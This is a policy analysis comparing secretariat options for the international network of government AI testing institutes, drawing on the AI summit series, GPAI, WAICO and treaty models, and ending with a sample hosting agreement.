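An update appeared on 15 July 2026. Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, find that the meetings have grown in scale and participation and that future hosts are known through 2028. But they argue that informal governance, agendas driven by the host and an ad hoc secretariat still limit the long-term effect on policy. They recommend:

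- a more durable secretariat
- a two-track model of participation
- coordination between hosts on the agenda
- technical meetings to complement the summits

They want to keep wider public engagement from displacing sustained work on governing the most advanced AI.

Temporary staff cause this problem because the officials who organised one summit go back to other jobs, and the next host has its own priorities. Nobody is then responsible for checking whether a company kept a promise it made two summits earlier. Knowing the hosts through 2028 gives governments time to arrange proper handovers, but a handover still depends on the outgoing team being available and the new one being interested.

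Brookings was less concerned about this in 2024, arguing that the network of AI institutions, including the summits and the national safety institutes, acts as a "secretariat" that provides continuity as presidencies rotate. It also considered this kind of network more agile than a single organisation and harder to capture.

The International AI Safety Report gives some support to both views. As Brookings would expect, it has outlived the summit that created it, even though the summits have no central office. But it survived because Britain kept paying for a secretariat after the summits had moved elsewhere. A network can look after a commitment only if one of its members agrees to do the work. The critics have a stake in the question, and more experience than most of working without a permanent home, since the update's 14 authors include Bengio and Jonathan Barry, who belongs to the safety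 report's secretariat at Mila.

### Five arrangements compared

The times below start from the first public commitment or proposal. For GPAI and the summits, the available dates allow only a rough comparison.

| Body | From decision to first output | Host of the secretariat | Membership | Who controls the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPAI, 2020–2024 | About two years to its launch, with few useful outputs afterwards | OECD | 15 governments, later 29 | Largely the French and Canadian centres |
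| International AI Safety Report | 6 months to the interim report, 14 to the full one | Britain's AISI, with staff at Mila | Independent writers, advised by nominees of 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN | The Chair, whom Britain appointed |
| UN scientific panel | 21 months, or 10 from the founding resolution | UN digital office, with six other UN bodies | 40 experts in a personal capacity | The panel's members |
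| Global Dialogue | 21 months to its first session, or 10 from the resolution | Four UN bodies jointly | All 193 UN member states, with other participants | Two co-chairs, within themes set by the resolution |
| AI summits | Declaration at the first summit, November 2023 | Each host country in turn | Mainly those the host invites | The host country |

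## Which arrangement suits the network of AI safety institutes

The AI summits also led to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), which connects government institutes that test advanced AI models. Governments meeting in Seoul in May 2024 agreed to create it, and its members first met in San Francisco that November. It still has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

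The institutes sit within different kinds of organisation and have different powers. As the Carnegie Endowment (2024) pointed out, the American one belongs to a standards agency and Singapore's to a university. The EU's AI Office has legal powers under the AI Act, while Britain's institute has no regulatory powers.

*Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) described the Network at its launch as more a gathering of separate bodies than a single organisation. The Network had no written procedure for admitting members or making decisions. The British and American institutes arranged meetings and circulated information, sometimes with help from departments such as the US State Department, and their governments paid for this directly.

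In San Diego in December 2025, the members dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from the Network's name, and Britain became the Network's coordinator. The coordinator helps to shape work on measuring AI, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The announcement mentions no budget, staff or end date, so Britain presumably pays for this work. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* says Britain will also lead the drafting of detailed guidance, and calls it "Network Coordinator in 2026". If the appointment covers only that year, members have until the end of December 2026 to renew it or choose a successor.

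### What the members have produced

In the Network's first year, members ran several joint tests of AI models to compare their methods. Since the Network changed its name, they have concentrated on written guidance. In February 2026 they published eight points of agreement and five open questions about evaluation. They agreed, for example, that evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they start, and should report enough detail for others to repeat the test. They also agreed to consider different languages, because a model's safeguards may work in one language and fail in another.

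By July three institutes had each written a paper on one of the open questions. Singapore's covered testing whole AI systems instead of models alone, France's covered setting priorities when money and time are short, and Canada's covered what evaluators should disclose. The two remaining questions were whether an evaluation should start from a theory of how the measured ability could cause harm, and how flexible report templates should be.

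The members also finished their first best-practice document that month, twenty months after the San Francisco meeting. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises outside evaluators on running existing tests that software can grade. It does not cover interpreting the results, probing a model's safeguards or measuring a model's tendency to misbehave. It also leaves to other publications most of the special problems of testing AI agents, the kind of testing that failed in that summer's break-in at Hugging Face. The members plan to take up agents next.

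All these documents are public advice, which a group without legal status can write. The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), nevertheless sees more at stake in the Network than advice. *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), from its parent agency NIST, says that CAISI will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network and calls for the Network's work to "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

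Other members surely pursue their own interests too. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that as coordinator Britain would "lead from the front". But these statements matter for the choice of a secretariat because staff in either institute would work for a government that openly regards the Network as a way to exert influence. The American wording also makes it hard to imagine China joining soon.

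### Calls for something larger

Since the July meeting in Seoul, much of the pressure for stronger institutions has come from political leaders. In September the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway led more than 30 mostly European countries in calling for tighter controls on the most advanced AI. *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026) summarises their demands, which include mandatory testing before release, independent evaluation and incident reporting. The signatories also want to explore a new international institution that could set standards, help to verify compliance and call states together when AI passes certain levels of capability.

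Two months later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) stated that no country, company or international organisation could manage all the risks alone. At an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a multilateral framework within a year and called for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

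Britain may be able to act on this. Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that it can use its G20 presidency to seek global guardrails, but will need the United States and China. The G20 includes China and India, neither of which belongs to the Network.

The Network's institutes already employ people who can test models, so governments could reasonably ask them to do some verification. But that would need a very different secretariat from the one that helps draft testing advice.

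### What the secretariat would need

*Safer together*, an article by the non-profit organisation The Future Society, lists eleven jobs for a secretariat. It was published on the OECD's AI policy website shortly before the San Francisco meeting. The jobs include organising meetings, aligning research plans, standardising evaluations, managing the admission of members and raising money. Few require special legal status. The table adds the more sensitive tasks that governments now have in mind.

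| Task | Legal personality | Immunities | Security clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling meetings and keeping records | No | No | No |
| Drafting shared test methods | No | No | Only for subjects such as weapons or cyberattacks |
| Running joint tests of public models | To buy computing, though a member's or host's will do | No | Rarely |
| Hiring staff and holding members' money | Yes, its own or a host's | Useful for tax and visas | No |
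| Passing on confidential test results | Yes, to sign confidentiality agreements | Yes, to protect files from court orders | Yes |
| Receiving incident reports | Useful | Yes, in case a company named in a report sues | For some reports |
| Checking compliance with agreed limits | Yes | Yes, for inspectors and their files | Yes |

Confidential results are the hardest of these to handle. Adan and colleagues see benefits in sharing some of them, since institutes without access to a model could learn from those that have it, and institutes would not repeat each other's work. But a company may refuse to let an institute test its model if the results will go to nine others. Some results also concern national security, such as how much a model helps with cyberattacks. Adan and colleagues therefore advised against giving the whole Network access to unreleased models. The Network also has no way to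 put pressure on the companies, which deal mostly with the British and American institutes.

A better secretariat would not solve this, because each government grants its own security clearances and does not have to trust people cleared by another. Only four of the ten members (Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States) belong to the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing partnership. A secretariat with staff from all ten countries would struggle to get permission to read the most sensitive files.

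The secretariat may not need to read the institutes' test results. It could keep a register of which institute has tested which model, on which subject, and whom to ask about it. The institutes would then exchange the results directly, under whatever agreements they already have. Even the register would need some protection, because the name of an unreleased model can be a commercial secret. Canada's paper on disclosure recommends a similar division, disclosing an evaluation's purpose and methods but keeping dangerous material secret, such as test questions on biological or chemical weapons.

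Adan and colleagues suggest that a more developed Network could have an information clearing house. They compare it with the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering, though the secure system that financial investigators use belongs to a separate organisation, the Egmont Group. They also list definitions of an AI incident among the things that institutes can share at very little risk. These definitions would be a sensible place to begin, because ten institutes cannot compare incident reports if they disagree about what an incident is.

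### Leaving the work with national institutes

The cheapest choice is to pass the secretariat from one member to the next, as the G7 does with its presidency. The Future Society argues that no country could then dominate for long, and each could bring its own expertise to the agenda. Komaitis argues more broadly for keeping the system distributed. He points to the internet, which grew without a central authority because separate organisations, connected by common rules, handled technical standards and address allocation. He would rather build up expertise in many places than create a global overseer, since governments that cannot test AI themselves will depend on the companies they want to regulate.

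His example also shows why even a loose network may need a host. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, relies on a non-profit, the Internet Society, for its legal home. Under rotation, with ten members and one-year terms, each institute would run the Network once a decade and hand over just as its staff had learned the job, a problem the AI summits already have. Smaller institutes might also be unable to pay for their turn.

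A fixed secretariat in one country would avoid the handovers. The Future Society says this model offers stable leadership and ready-made infrastructure. Adan and colleagues mention the British institute as a candidate because of its resources, and the American one because most of the leading AI companies are in the United States. Britain has the further advantage that its institute already tests models, employs people cleared to see secret material and houses the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report.

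The Future Society's comparison of a fixed national secretariat with the World Bank is misleading. The Bank has its headquarters in Washington, but it has its own legal personality, staff and immunities, and does not have to obey the US government. A national institute's staff work for one government. In June 2025 the US commerce secretary told CAISI to develop guidelines on AI security and help industry with voluntary standards. An American secretariat for the Network would have had to follow the commerce secretary's priorities as well as the members'.

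Adan and colleagues preferred that officials from the best-developed institutes, probably the British and American ones, hold a few permanent posts, while one to three other members fill the rest in turn. The members could set this up almost immediately, and it would preserve some institutional memory without creating a separate centre of power. It would also give two countries a permanent advantage. Adan and colleagues accepted that for a small technical group, and they expected more rotation as other institutes grew.

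### Borrowing from the OECD or the UN

An international organisation would look more neutral. The Future Society expects one to bring credibility, contact with countries that have no institute, legal immunity, and a fair way to collect money, for example in proportion to GDP. But it also expects slower decisions, less attention to the most advanced AI, and more difficulty working with companies, which may not want to give a large diplomatic organisation access to unreleased models.

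The OECD is the more natural host for technical work, since it already has AI specialists and a network of experts. Seven of the Network's members belong to the OECD and the EU takes part in its work, but Kenya and Singapore do not belong. If the OECD ran the secretariat as one of its own programmes, these two would probably have less say than the others, and the Network could become part of the OECD's existing AI work, as GPAI did.

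A UN body would be the most open host. Guterres made the basic argument at a conference in Shanghai in July, saying that "every nation needs a seat at the table" (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). With a UN host, China and India would not have to apply to a group that others had founded.

The American government, which forced a vote against the members of the UN's scientific panel, would be the main obstacle to hosting the Network at the UN. If it left, the Network would lose one of the two institutes with the closest ties to AI companies. Even The Future Society, which calls the UN an indispensable partner, advises the Network to choose carefully which UN processes it joins, to protect its independence and technical focus.

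### An association inside a host

The institutes could instead follow the FSB's model by forming a Swiss association and asking an international organisation to employ the staff. Members of an association need not be states, which suits a group that includes a university centre in Singapore and an office of the European Commission.

A hosted body can admit countries that are not members of its host. FATF's secretariat works from the OECD's headquarters in Paris, yet China, India and Singapore belong to FATF but not to the OECD. The OECD could therefore employ the Network's staff without deciding who may join the Network. The Network's articles of association could include the membership tiers that Adan and colleagues proposed. Countries with established institutes would vote, countries with newer programmes would be associates, and companies or research centres could observe.

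The writers suggested using such tiers either to make China an associate member or to let particular Chinese research centres attend as observers without the government. An association could arrange either more easily, since it could change its rules without asking ten parliaments, but it could not make the United States agree.

An association cannot bind governments, and if its office were in Paris, it would depend on the OECD's agreement with France to protect its staff and files. Its members would also have to find the money to run it, because the OECD has no reason to support it as generously as the BIS supports the FSB.

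### A new treaty organisation

Jianyun Huang, a law researcher at Sun Yat-sen University in China, makes the legal case for a treaty body in Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026). A company can release a model in one country and have users everywhere within seconds, so no single state can regulate it effectively. Experts and campaigners can recommend rules, but only governments can make them binding. A treaty could set safety standards, provide for monitoring and settle disputes. It could also give poorer countries an equal vote, which they will not get in a network of institutes.

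Huang admits that this would be slow, and that disagreements among members of the International Atomic Energy Agency often cause deadlock. In response, he proposes a framework treaty with few obligations, to which governments would add protocols as they agreed on them. One protocol could create a facility for evaluating the most advanced models.

Huang also describes a lighter method from civil aviation. Countries that depart from the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization must notify it of the differences, and he thinks this visibility to their peers has done much to make them comply. The Network could copy this without a treaty if each institute published a list of where its own tests depart from the shared guidance.

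China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is a treaty organisation, but it differs slightly from the one Huang wants. It had grown from 29 original signatories to 37 participating countries by August 2026, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. Kenya belongs to both WAICO and the network of AI safety institutes, while India belongs to neither.

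The law professor Magliveras (2026) lists WAICO's functions, which include building AI capacity, matching suppliers with users and coordinating technical standards. The list includes no inspection powers. Members will pay contributions based on a scale that the Universal Postal Union uses, and the organisation may take money from companies and individuals if its council approves.

Magliveras worries most that the agreement enters into force after only three ratifications. If members cannot reach consensus, two thirds of those present and voting can decide. He argues that with three members, two would form a quorum and a single vote could carry a decision. That would happen only if the other member present abstained, because one vote out of two is less than two thirds. But his general point holds, because three members are too few for a world organisation.

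China's legislature voted to ratify WAICO's creation on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). China was the first country to ratify, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026), so WAICO needed two more ratifications before it could legally exist. More than fifteen months had passed since China proposed it, even though it had a rich sponsor and required unusually few ratifications. The Network's members would probably take longer to create an organisation this way, since the American government is wary of ceding authority over AI to international bodies.

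### Scoring the six options

The scores below are judgements on a scale from 1 (poor) to 5 (good). For the two national options, the "host" is the government whose institute does the work. The association is assumed to sit inside the OECD.

| Option | Speed | Legitimacy | Freedom from the host | Ease of separation | Protection of secrets | Openness to China and India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
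| Rotating national secretariat | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Fixed national secretariat | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Programme run by the OECD | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Secretariat in a UN body | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Association inside a host | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Standalone treaty body | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 |

A fixed national secretariat scores 5 for speed because Britain is already doing the secretariat's work. The association scores 3 because the FSB took about seven months to go from its recommendation to a signed agreement, and the Network would also have to find a host. The treaty body's high marks for freedom and separation mean little because it has no host to resist or leave.

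No option scores 5 for protecting secrets. Britain can vouch for its own staff, but other governments still have to trust Britain. A treaty body could eventually write good secrecy rules, but it would have to build secure systems and earn governments' trust from scratch.

The marks for openness are the most debatable. India already works with the OECD through GPAI, while China does not, so a programme run by the OECD gets a 2. The association gets a 4 because of FATF's membership, but FATF admitted China in 2007, when China's relations with the United States were much better. A reader who thinks that precedent is out of date could lower the score to 2 or 3.

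### How the task changes the ranking

The next table counts only the criteria that matter for each task, because adding up all six columns would give secrecy the same weight for a guide to multiple-choice tests as for a report on a stolen model. Speed counts twice for shared measurement because advice on testing goes out of date quickly.

| Task | Criteria counted | Rotating | Fixed national | OECD programme | UN body | Association | Treaty body |
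|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared measurement | Speed (twice), legitimacy, freedom, separation, openness | 20 | 17 | 15 | 17 | 22 | 20 |
| Crisis communication | Speed, secrecy, openness | 9 | 10 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| Checking compliance | Legitimacy, freedom, secrecy, openness | 11 | 8 | 9 | 12 | 14 | 15 |

An association scores highest for shared measurement. Outside evaluators will use the guidance more readily if it does not look like one country's policy, and the staff need continuity more than secrecy. Speed carries extra weight because evaluators cannot wait several years for a treaty. If speed counted only once, the association and the treaty body would tie at 19.

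In a crisis, members might need to warn one another within hours that someone had stolen a model or that AI agents were attacking computer networks. An institute with secure lines and staff on call at night can do this best, so a fixed national secretariat comes first by one point. If reaching China matters most and openness is counted twice, the UN body and the association tie at 13, ahead of the other four at 11 or less. Even then, governments would do better to call each other directly in a crisis, and the secretariat could keep the contact list up to date and organise exercises.

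A treaty body scores highest on only one task, checking compliance with agreed limits, and the scores understate its advantage there. An association of institutes cannot give inspectors the right they need to enter a data centre or examine a model. Governments would have to create that right by treaty or in their own laws. They would first have to agree on the limits, and then on how to measure whether a company had exceeded them.

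In the meantime, the institutes could work on measurement, much as the preparatory commission for the chemical weapons treaty worked on inspections. This also partly answers Komaitis, who thinks the proposal for a new institution deserves more thought. Governments would first build the expertise he wants, and could decide about the institution once they knew what it would have to check.

An association inside the OECD looks best for the work the Network does now, with crisis warnings left to the national institutes. Its advantage over rotation is small and would disappear if the hosting agreement were badly written.

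### A sample hosting agreement

If the ten institutes formed an association and asked the OECD to employ a secretariat of twelve, the Network would need about 4.8 million Swiss francs a year, plus whatever the OECD charged for offices and services. This estimate assumes the FSB's annual spending of about 400,000 francs per member of staff. The clauses below would fit on about two pages.

| Clause | What the parties agree | Failure it guards against |
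|---|---|---|
| 1. Roles | The Network decides what to study and publish. The host provides staff contracts, offices and administration, and takes no part in technical decisions. | Confusion over which organisation owns the work, as at GPAI |
| 2. Director | The Network's board chooses, appraises and can dismiss the director. The host puts these decisions into effect unless they break employment law. | An employer that alone decides whether the head of the secretariat stays, as at the IPCC |
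| 3. Loyalty | The host writes into every contract that staff serve only the Network in their work. The director chooses the staff. | Employees who must weigh the board's wishes against their career with the host |
| 4. Loans of staff | Member institutes may supply up to four of the twelve staff, and no institute more than one. They give six months' notice before recalling anyone. | Domination by one country, or the sudden loss of staff when a government changes its mind |
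| 5. Contributions | Members promise five years of payments on a scale based on GDP. No member pays more than 20% of the budget. The Network saves six months' costs. | Dependence on one payer |
| 6. Prices and service | The host publishes a price list and raises it only with inflation. It pays invoices within 30 days, fills posts within 90 and reports its results each year. | Surprise charges, and delays that nobody can prove |
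| 7. Publications | The host may comment on drafts in writing within ten working days. It cannot delay publication. The Network publishes the comments within two years. | Quiet changes to findings that suit the host |
| 8. Secrets | The secretariat holds no confidential test results, only a register of who tested what. The host's other staff cannot open the register, and the host's immunities cover it. | A leak that makes companies stop cooperating with every institute |
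| 9. Incidents | The member that reports an incident chooses who receives the report. The secretariat forwards it within two hours, without editing it. | Warnings that arrive late, or reach a government the sender does not trust |
| 10. Membership | The Network alone admits members and observers. The host lets their representatives into meetings even if their countries do not belong to the host. | Exclusion of Kenya or Singapore now, or of China or India later |
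| 11. Independence | The host cannot merge the Network with its own AI work unless two thirds of the members agree. | Absorption by a host with steadier funding |
| 12. Ending | The agreement lasts five years and ends unless both sides renew it. Either side can leave earlier with 24 months' notice. The host then runs payroll for up to a year at the existing price, and staff keep their pension contributions. | A rushed and expensive exit like the Global Fund's |

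The fifth clause sets the 20% limit mainly because of the United States, which would pay far more on a pure GDP scale. If it paid the maximum and then left, the Network would lose about 960,000 francs a year. The reserve of 2.4 million francs would cover that gap for two and a half years, long enough to raise other contributions or cut staff in an orderly way.

The same clause will probably be the hardest to negotiate. Many government institutes receive their funding one year at a time, so they cannot promise five years of payments. The members could accept a weaker promise, such as a year's notice before anyone stops paying, but they would then need a larger reserve.

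The eighth clause also has a drawback, because a secretariat that never sees confidential results cannot notice when two institutes have found the same danger in different models. One of the institutes would have to spot the pattern from the register and ask the other. Members could later allow two or three cleared officials to compare results, but only with the consent of the companies and governments that supplied the information.

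Members would have the most influence over these terms before they chose a host. They could send the draft to the OECD with a six-month deadline, as governments did with the World Bank over the loss and damage fund, and name another candidate in case the OECD refused. Britain could continue as coordinator until the new staff started work, if members extended its role beyond 2026.
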